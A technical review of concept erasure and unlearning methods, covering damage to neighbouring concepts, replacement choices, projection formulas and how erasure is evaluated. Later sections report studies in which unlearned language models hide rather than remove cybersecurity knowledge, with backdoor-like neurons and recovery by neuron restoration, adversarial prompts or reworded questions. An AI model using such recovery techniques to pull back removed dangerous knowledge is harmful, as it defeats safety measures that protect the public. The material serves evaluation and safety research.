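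EraseBench also has a category for subsets and supersets, in which recognition of neighbours fell from 92.1% to 66.9% with MACE, 60.1% with AdvUnlearn and 36.7% with Receler. In the main example, however, EraseBench erases "goldfish" and tests "guppy" and "koi", which are siblings of the erased concept rather than its parents or children. The figures are therefore weak evidence about whether a parent survives the erasure of its child.

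Erasure can also damage picture quality without much effect on recognition rates. UCE barely reduced the recognition of neighbouring objects, but after it erased "cat", an automatic score that is higher for pictures with fewer visual flaws fell from 87.7 to 72.4. Eleven people also compared pictures of neighbours from before and after UCE's edits, and they generally preferred the quality of the originals.

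One remedy is to give the method a list of neighbours to preserve. When Amara and colleagues added similar animals such as tigers and panthers to this list, pictures of neighbours improved but did not fully recover. As the list grew, the erased cats began to reappear. Adding unrelated entries such as "house" and "boat" did not prevent the flaws. In a separate test, erasing a concept together with its paraphrases gave a better score for freedom from flaws (78.3) than erasing it alone (71.9), so broader erasure doesn't always harm neighbours more.

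### The choice of replacement

Many methods redirect the erased prompt to a replacement, and the choice of replacement affects neighbouring concepts. Bui and colleagues compared several replacements for one object in each NetFive group. A synonym did the least damage to the neighbours but hardly erased the target. Unrelated objects and the empty prompt erased the target but harmed its neighbours. Of the replacements that erased the target, a close relative preserved the neighbours best, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer".

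Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), searches for such a replacement while it trains. It mixes the target's 100 nearest words and favours mixtures that differ from the target but are sensitive to the edit. In a test with ten ImageNet classes, the researchers erased five at a time. After AGE, a classifier included the correct class in its top five guesses for 95.6% of pictures of the preserved classes, compared with 97.6% before the edit and 49.5% after UCE. AGE left the erased classes detectable in 4.3% of pictures, whereas UCE removed them completely.

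Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SELECT*, measured the effect of the replacement more directly by varying it for ten targets while keeping the rest of the method fixed. The table shows the average fall in the model's response to each kind of concept, with replacements for "cat" as examples.

| Replacement | Fall for the target | Fall for neighbours | Fall for random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
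| Near-synonym ("kitten") | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Look-alike ("tiger") | 10.1% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| General or empty ("animal") | 12.9% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Sibling ("rabbit") | 15.5% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Unrelated ("chair") | 25.3% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

A small drop in this kind of score can reflect a large visible change. In another of their tests, CLIP's similarity score for "cat" fell by only 24%, while the recognition rate fell from 100% to zero.

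The damage was again concentrated among neighbours. Sibling replacements, which share the target's parent category but not its defining features, gave the most suppression for a given amount of damage to neighbours. The ratio of suppression to damage was 6.8 for siblings, 5.6 for unrelated replacements and 5.0 for general ones. A fairer comparison would adjust the strength of each edit so that all suppressed the target equally.

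SELECT automates the choice. A language model proposes siblings, and SELECT discards those that share too many typical associations with the target. It then picks the sibling that fits most naturally into the target's prompts and adds the best of the others to the list of preserved concepts.

Zhang and colleagues combined SELECT with SPEED, an editing method that uses a formula, and erased nine objects one at a time. The target remained recognisable in 0.5% of pictures with SELECT, compared with 45.9% with an empty replacement and 35.6% with "ground" as the replacement. Synonyms remained recognisable in 7.6%, 49.5% and 44.1% of pictures respectively. The figures for neighbouring concepts were almost the same with all three (92.5%, 91.4% and 91.6%), so SELECT mainly made erasure more complete without extra damage to neighbours. SELECT changed both the replacement and the list of preserved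 concepts, and these results don't separate the two effects.

The choice of replacement mattered most for some of the broader concepts. With an empty replacement, SPEED left dogs recognisable in 97.5% of pictures but corgis in only 17.5%. Zhang and colleagues also traced which of the generator's cross-attention layers contributed to each erasure. Concepts whose erasure depended on more layers tended to be harder to suppress, with a correlation of about 0.4 among objects. For example, erasing "dog" depended on more layers than erasing "corgi". This fits the idea that a concept with many visual forms is harder to erase with one edit, although the researchers did not test the sub-types of such concepts separately.

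### A direction that avoids the neighbours

Another way to protect neighbouring concepts is to change the direction that the edit deletes. An earlier method, AdaVD, subtracts from each cross-attention value vector its component along the target concept's value vector. If the target is Bruce Lee, that vector also encodes many features that all faces share, so subtracting the component can degrade images of other people's faces.

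CARE, which Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, introduced, starts from a few concepts to keep, called anchors. If the $M$ rows of a matrix $B$ are the anchors' value vectors, CARE replaces $t$ with

$$d=\Big(\tfrac1M B^\top B+\gamma I\Big)^{-1}t .$$

The inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ that lie along directions in which the anchors have large components. A larger $\gamma$ moves $d$ closer to the direction of $t$, while a smaller one protects the anchors more.

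For example, suppose the first coordinate represents what faces share and the second represents what is specific to the target. Let the target be $t=(1,1)$ and the only anchor be $(1,0)$. Deleting $t$ removes half of the anchor's squared length. With $\gamma=0.2$, CARE deletes the direction $(0.83,\,5)$, which removes only 2.7% of the anchor's squared length. The target keeps 34% of its own squared length, almost all of it in the shared coordinate. As with PARSE's protected subspace, the protection would extend to any sub-type that resembles an anchor.

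When Upman and colleagues erased Bruce Lee, CARE changed pictures of Tom Cruise and Marilyn Monroe less than AdaVD did. The standard distance between pictures before and after the edit was 5.9 with CARE and 13.1 with AdaVD for Cruise, and 3.3 and 6.7 for Monroe. CARE also erased Bruce Lee more thoroughly, lowering his CLIP similarity from 30.8 to 18.4, compared with 20.7 for AdaVD. It was less successful with several targets at once. When they erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, Mickey's similarity was 22.6 with CARE and 19.9 with AdaVD.

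The edit is sensitive to $\gamma$. In a smaller test on Bruce Lee, reducing $\gamma$ from 0.2 to 0.1 raised the similarity from 17.2 to 30.0, so the edit no longer erased anything. Anchors that are too close to the target also weaken the edit. With closely related anchors, the similarity was 22.9, and pictures of Tom Cruise changed more than with the standard anchors. The best anchors therefore represent what the target shares with its neighbours without being almost identical to the target.

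### Updates that leave listed concepts unchanged

UCE only balances preservation against erasure, so it can shift a preserved prompt that overlaps with the target. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* makes preservation a strict condition instead. Its first projection maps the target's prompt vector $c$ to the closest replacement in the space spanned by chosen safe concepts, which keeps the change small.

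The second projection splits off $c_\perp$, the part of $c$ that is perpendicular to every preserved prompt. If $M$ is the old weight matrix and $v^*$ its output for the replacement, the new matrix is

$$M'=M+(v^*-Mc)\,\frac{c_\perp^\top}{\|c_\perp\|^2}.$$

A preserved prompt $p$ has $c_\perp\cdot p=0$, so its output does not change. For the target $c$, $c_\perp\cdot c=\|c_\perp\|^2$, so its output becomes $v^*$.

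Preserving a prompt that lies close to the target makes the update larger. If the two are unit vectors with cosine $\rho$ and nothing else is on the list, $c_\perp$ has length $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, and the size of the update grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The same factor appears in the bound by Samanta and colleagues. Concepts on the list are safe, but an unlisted neighbour can move further than it would without the list. If the list is long enough, $c_\perp$ can vanish. The method can therefore protect only the main directions of a long list, which preserves each concept approximately.

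In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the researchers erased ten ImageNet objects one at a time. On average, a classifier still recognised the erased object in 0.8% of pictures, compared with 7.8% for UCE and 9.6% for AGE. Its accuracy on the other nine objects fell by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for UCE and 5.6 for AGE. Accuracy on these objects still fell because the matrix also receives information about each word's position and the surrounding words, which the formula does not include. In FLUX, a newer image generator, the researchers edited an earlier layer to avoid the problem with position. Accuracy on other objects then fell by an average of 0.6 points, compared with 2.2 for UCE.

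These are good results for preservation in general, but the ten objects include a church, a golf ball and a French horn, which are not closely related. A harder test would erase one breed of spaniel and measure how well the other spaniel breeds are preserved.

### Deciding where a concept ends

All these repairs require a decision about what to keep. When Amara and colleagues erased the style of Hieronymus Bosch, the edited models imitated Albrecht Altdorfer poorly. Erasing Edgar Degas's style also changed pictures in the style of Mary Cassatt. EraseBench counts both effects as damage, but styles have no agreed boundaries. A living painter who wants to stop imitations might object if users could still get close copies by naming a similar painter. But if the erasure also removed the similar painter's style, that painter's admirers would lose something nobody had asked to remove.

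The same ambiguity affects ordinary objects. EraseBench treats a tiger as a neighbour of "cat", which is reasonable for someone who wants to remove pets. But the tiger is a sub-type if the goal is to remove the whole cat family, and an erasure that leaves it intact is then incomplete. Measuring the model cannot settle which reading is right, because that depends on the purpose of the erasure.

The person who configures the method often chooses which neighbouring concepts to preserve without saying so. In CARE, six anchors per target largely determine what survives. In SELECT, the language model DeepSeek generates the siblings, and in AGE the training procedure selects from nearby words. The painter and the model's users have no say in any of these procedures. The lists of concepts to erase and to preserve can also overlap. When Zhang and colleagues erased a hundred artists together, one target's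 sibling could be another target, so they preserved a fixed list of a hundred other artists instead.

A model's owner could make the decision openly by listing the sub-types to remove and the neighbours to keep before the edit, and testing every entry. If a sub-type's direction is nearly parallel to a neighbour's, as may well be the case for similar painters, a linear edit can remove one and keep the other only by greatly amplifying other signals. Avoiding that means either leaving part of the target in place or losing part of the neighbour.

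## How the success of erasure is measured

An edit can pass one test and fail another, because some tests check whether information about the concept remains in a representation and others check the model's output. The first kind matters most for shared embeddings, while the second usually matters more for image generators.

### Probes

A linear probe always performs at chance on the data used to fit LEACE, so an evaluation needs separate sets of examples for fitting the edit, training the probe and testing the probe. With embeddings of 768 numbers, a linear probe can perfectly separate almost any labelling of 769 examples, so a high score on its own training examples is little evidence that the concept remains.

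A probe can also do badly on new data because it had too few training examples. To check for this, the engineer can train the same kind of probe on the unedited representations. If that probe can't predict the concept either, a score at chance after the edit is not evidence of erasure.

If a nonlinear probe fails to detect a concept after erasure, this shows only that its type of classifier could not learn to detect the concept from that amount of data. It is therefore safer to train several types and report the result of the most accurate one.

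Each sub-type also needs its own probe or a measure like the conditional AUROC, because a probe for "violence" tests only the pooled label.

A successful probe of a language model is also hard to interpret because the model's representations contain information about the prompt. A probe could detect that a prompt mentions guns, for example, even if the model had learned nothing else about them. *Suppression is not Deletion* tested methods that train code-writing models to stop using outdated library functions, and found that linear probes could still distinguish outdated functions from current ones. This suggests that the models retained the distinction, but probing a model that never learned the material would show how much of the probes' success comes from the prompt alone.

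### Detectors and question benchmarks

An output detector estimates how often a generator still produces the concept. False alarms make an edit look less effective than it is. Suppose the concept is violence, and a detector flags 40% of the unedited model's pictures and wrongly flags 5% of peaceful ones. If an edit removes all the violence, the detector still flags 5% of the pictures, so the measured reduction is 87.5% instead of 100%.

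Missed pictures don't distort the measured percentage reduction if the detector misses the same proportion before and after the edit, because the proportion cancels out. But an edit may leave less obvious violence that the detector misses more often, which makes the reduction look too large. A ruined picture can also count as a success, as with RECE's off-topic pictures for illegal activity. People should therefore check a sample of pictures from each sub-type.

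The usual test for language models is a set of multiple-choice questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) contains 3,668 of them on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Guessing among the four options gives 25% accuracy, so erasure should be measured by how much of the accuracy above 25% it removes. If accuracy falls from 45% to 30%, erasure has removed three quarters of the accuracy above chance, although the total score has fallen by only a third.

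A model can score badly on a multiple-choice test without having lost the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) warns that these tests may not reflect what a model writes when it answers freely. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), the scoring program recorded 25% whenever it could not find a choice in the answer, so a model that gave the right answer in the wrong format scored the same as one that guessed. This explained the low accuracy of some unlearned models. Overall, though, accuracy based on the written answers agreed closely with accuracy based on the model's internal scores, and some methods remained effective when the experimenters changed the prompts.

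Testing a model on single facts can also miss what it can infer from other facts. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that models could often infer an apparently erased fact from related facts, even ones to which they assigned low confidence. For example, a model that no longer states which country someone was born in might still be able to name the city, which implies the country.

### Avoiding a concept or losing the ability to produce it

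*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an image generator can stop producing a concept. In avoidance, the edit steers the model away from the concept when a prompt names it, but the model may still be able to draw it. In destruction, the edit makes pictures of the concept unlikely whatever the input. The prompt may still guide the model towards the concept, but the model draws something similar instead.

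They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects, such as a church and a garbage truck, and three artists' styles. Besides ordinary prompts, they used four kinds of test:

- **Input search** looks for artificial word vectors or unusual prompts that bring the concept back.
- **Visual context** gives the edited model an incomplete picture of the concept and asks it to fill in the rest.
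- **Added noise** makes the generation process more random, so that the model explores pictures it would not normally reach.
- **Tracing** strengthens the edit gradually and records what the model draws in place of the concept.

The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept in the main tests. The last column gives the recognition rate for the other concepts in the study, which erasure should leave intact.

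| Method | Ordinary prompt | Search for word vectors | Adversarial prompt | Completing a begun picture | Added noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
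| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |

Gradient ascent trains the model to make pictures of the concept less likely. ESD-u fine-tunes the denoising network, while ESD-x fine-tunes only its cross-attention layers.

All seven methods appear successful when tested with ordinary prompts. Their results differ widely under the search for word vectors, from 0.6% for gradient ascent to 71.2% for UCE. The three methods that best resisted this search also damaged other concepts the most.

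Tracing gave some support to the distinction between avoidance and destruction. As the edit grew stronger, gradient ascent and task vectors tended to produce one consistent replacement for the concept, while the two versions of ESD produced more varied pictures. But Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can also lead to a consistent replacement, and some methods fit neither description well. STEREO was robust to the input searches, but a model edited with it often finished a picture of the concept that the original model had begun.

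The noise test gives each method more chances to fail, because the researchers generated 24 pictures per prompt and kept the one most similar to the concept. If a model produces the concept in 1% of ordinary pictures, it has a 21% chance of producing it at least once in 24 independent attempts. That is not far below the 27.7% for ESD-u, so a fair comparison would also allow 24 attempts without the added noise.

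In one version of the context test, the researchers masked the centre of a picture and the model filled it in. The classifier still recognised the concept in 62–69% of the pictures completed by edited models, compared with 78% for the unedited model. These results are also hard to interpret because the mask covered only about a fifth of the picture and the classifier was given the whole picture. CLIP similarity inside the masked area is more informative. It fell from 29.5 for the unedited model to 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO.

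These results are averages over 13 concepts, and Lu and colleagues did not study abstract ideas such as "violence". The results therefore show that a test with ordinary prompts can miss an ability that survives erasure, but not how that ability varies between the sub-types of a broad concept.

### Tests that put information back

A recovery test can itself supply some of the information that the erased model then appears to have retained. In the test that starts from partly denoised images, the original model carried out the first 10 of 50 denoising steps, which may already have fixed the object's outline. STEREO scored 21.2% in this test, but only 3.2% when the original model carried out five steps.

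*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) makes a similar objection to tests of language models. If an unlearned model's accuracy rises after it is retrained on the erased topic, it may have learned the answers again. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by retraining models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to remove, then measuring accuracy on other facts that could not be guessed from those. The retraining restored 88% of the original accuracy on the other facts, so much of the information must still have been in the weights.

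The same concern applies to restoring parts of the original model, as Samanta and colleagues did with an old bias. That bias is a single number, so it can't contain much information about the concept, but a large set of old weights could.

### Anthropic Fellows: hidden answers

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (November 2026) reported that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. They used public models that others had trained to forget material related to the cybersecurity part of WMDP.

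According to the news site Infobae, the unlearned models' accuracy fell towards chance on the standard test of 1,987 questions. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the full text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the original model had got right.

A model can rank some answers correctly without knowing the subject. Guessing would put the right answer first about a quarter of the time, and a model could do better if the right answer's wording gives it away. Selecting questions that the original model got right may also favour questions with such clues. The 14 models exceeded 50%, well above guessing, but running the same test on a model that never saw the material would give a better baseline than guessing.

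Shone and Dunlap also looked for the cause inside the models. The methods that did best on the standard test behaved like a backdoor, a hidden response triggered by a particular kind of input. According to Infobae, some neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text but stayed only weakly active on other text. Their activity disrupted the calculation of the answer. Other methods, including gradient ascent, seemed to let the model work out the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the end.

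The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) that attempts to reverse the unlearning by restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons returned some correct answers to first place in some models. Restoring random neurons had almost no effect, as Infobae notes, so the result depended on which neurons the researchers chose.

In models unlearned with K-FADE and CUT, the training shifted the internal signal for cybersecurity questions in one main direction. When Shone and Dunlap removed only that shift, the share of questions for which the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. This is stronger evidence of hidden knowledge than restoring neurons, because removing a direction does not restore the old weights. It also suggests that the count of 14 is too low. If the shares refer to the same questions, these models were below the 50%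 mark until the researchers removed the shift.

The count is not broken down by sub-topic. A model that lost most of the material but kept everything about one kind of attack could fall below 50% and look like a successful erasure. The study also did not test whether the remaining knowledge would help anyone carry out an attack.

Infobae also reports that the researchers think a method that really removed the knowledge might do worse on today's tests, because cybersecurity is connected to other subjects that a model must keep to do well on them. They suggest separating dangerous information from the rest when a model is first trained.

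### Microsoft Research: changed questions

*Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a Microsoft Research post from the same month, describes a stress test that changes how the questions are asked. The full results are in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, August 2026). The researchers trained a small Llama model on information about 200 fictitious authors, then used several methods to make it forget some of them.

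The stress test used 20 questions about each of two authors that the model had to forget. A second language model reworded and reframed the questions in eight ways and tried again when an attempt failed. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed. The researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a leak.

| Unlearning method | Forget Quality | Leak rate, all eight kinds of prompt | Leak rate, multiple-choice prompts |
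|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0% |

Forget Quality measures how closely the unlearned model's behaviour on the forgotten questions matches that of a model that never learned the answers. The leak rates are close to the unprotected model's 87.5%, even though the Forget Quality scores look good. Multiple-choice prompts produced the fewest leaks, which is another reason not to rely on that format alone.

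These figures probably overstate how much the models remembered. The paper's main example of a leak is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from the name. A person who checked ten responses found that the judge had counted two plausible but wrong answers as leaks and missed one real leak. Testing a model that had never seen the two authors would show how much of the leak rate comes from guessing.

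But high Forget Quality is also weak evidence of forgetting. It is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two models, so a high value means only that the test found no clear difference. With 40 questions, the test can miss a fairly large difference.

The researchers also translated the questions into seven languages, without trying to trick the models, and counted only 33 of 1,116 responses (2.95%) as leaks. They scored these responses by how many words they shared with the reference answer, so a correct answer in different words or another script could go uncounted. The low rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that erasure worked better in those languages.

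Gupta and colleagues report their results by method, type of prompt and language, but not by kind of fact, such as birthplaces or book titles. Such a breakdown seems worthwhile because methods with similar averages may have left different facts in place. The correlation between two methods' leakage scores on the same question and type of prompt was never above 0.29, though errors by the judge would also lower these correlations.

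### Scores for what should survive

A score for retained ability usually covers either general skills or a few concepts outside the target. Lu and colleagues tested each edited model on the other 12 concepts in their study. After erasing churches, for example, they tested the model on golf balls and French horns. Damage tends to be concentrated in closely related concepts, so a test on such distant ones can miss most of it.

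Gupta and colleagues combine nine measurements of retained ability into a single score. They measure three kinds of performance on each of three sets of questions, which cover the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and general facts. The score is the harmonic mean of these measurements (the reciprocal of their average reciprocal), which stays low if any one value is very low. For example, the harmonic mean of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.25, whereas their ordinary average is 0.63. The score therefore reveals a serious loss more clearly than an ordinary average would, but it does not show which measurement fell.

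### What an average hides

Suppose that 80% of the violent pictures from an image generator show bloodshed, 10% show gunfights and 10% show riots. An edit suppresses these sub-types by 95%, 20% and 20%. The average suppression is

$$0.8\times95\%+0.1\times20\%+0.1\times20\%=80\% ,$$

but suppression in the worst case is only 20%. Of every 100 violent pictures that the generator used to produce, 20 remain, and 16 of them show gunfights or riots. For a user who asks only for gunfights, the edit has changed very little.

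Giving the three sub-types equal weight lowers the average to 45%, and their harmonic mean is 27%. Both figures are closer to the worst case than the original average is, but neither shows which sub-types survived.

Large benchmarks can have the same problem. Cybersecurity questions make up 54% of WMDP, so a score pooled over all its questions would depend mostly on that subject. Separate scores for the three subjects are better, but each subject still contains many sub-topics.

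The result for the worst sub-type also needs careful interpretation, because chance affects the lowest of several measurements more than their average. Suppose an edit suppresses each of ten sub-types by exactly 80%, and the unedited model always produces the requested sub-type. With 20 test pictures per sub-type, the lowest measured suppression would average about 66% by chance alone.

### A proposed reporting standard

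*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that no standard evaluation reliably distinguishes suppressed behaviour from real forgetting. The standard below is a proposal, not an established practice. It would not settle that question, but it would show which parts of a concept an edit covers. For each sub-type $s$, let $b_s$ be the rate at which the unedited model produces it when asked, and $a_s$ the rate after the edit. Its coverage is then

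$$C_s=1-\frac{a_s}{b_s}.$$

For multiple-choice questions or probes, an engineer should first subtract the score expected from guessing from both values. A report on an edit would include:

- **Coverage of every labelled sub-type**, with the unedited rate and the number of test examples.
- **The worst sub-type**, by name, with a margin of error.
- **Coverage of held-out sub-types.** The engineer fits the edit without any examples of gunfights, tests it on gunfights, and repeats this for every sub-type.
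- **The effect on each neighbouring concept**, including the one that suffers most.

The table shows what such a report might look like for the edit in the averaging example. All the figures are invented.

| Concept | Unedited | Edited | Coverage | Coverage when held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloodshed | 90% | 4.5% | 95% | 35% |
| Gunfights | 80% | 64% | 20% | 15% |
| Riots | 70% | 56% | 20% | 5% |
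| Surgery (keep) | 90% | 63% | – | – |
| Target shooting (keep) | 80% | 76% | – | – |

This edit would be unsuitable for a generator that must not produce violence. It misses most gunfights and riots, and it has already reduced the rate for surgery by 30%. The held-out results also suggest it would do little against a kind of violence that nobody listed.

Rare sub-types need enough test examples of their own. If a model produces no gunfights in 10 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, using a 95% confidence limit. If it produces none in 300 attempts, that limit falls to about 1%. A test set with the same number of examples for each sub-type is therefore more useful than one in which sub-types appear as often as they naturally occur.

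Held-out tests require one extra edit for each sub-type held out. This takes much less compute for methods that use a formula than for those that retrain a model. An engineer with limited compute could hold out only the sub-types that differ most from the others, since the edit is most likely to miss those.

A report on erasure can use any of the measures above. For embeddings, it would include results from linear and nonlinear probes on new data. For a model that others can download, it would also include recovery tests, because an edit with high coverage on ordinary prompts may hide a sub-type without removing it. Each test needs the unedited model as a baseline and, where possible, a model that never learned the concept.

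Held-out tests only estimate the risk that erasure misses a sub-type nobody has labelled, and the estimate will be too optimistic if that sub-type differs from all the listed ones. People can look for such sub-types by examining the violent pictures the model still produces after the edit and grouping those that fit no existing label. They can then add any new groups to the list for the next edit.
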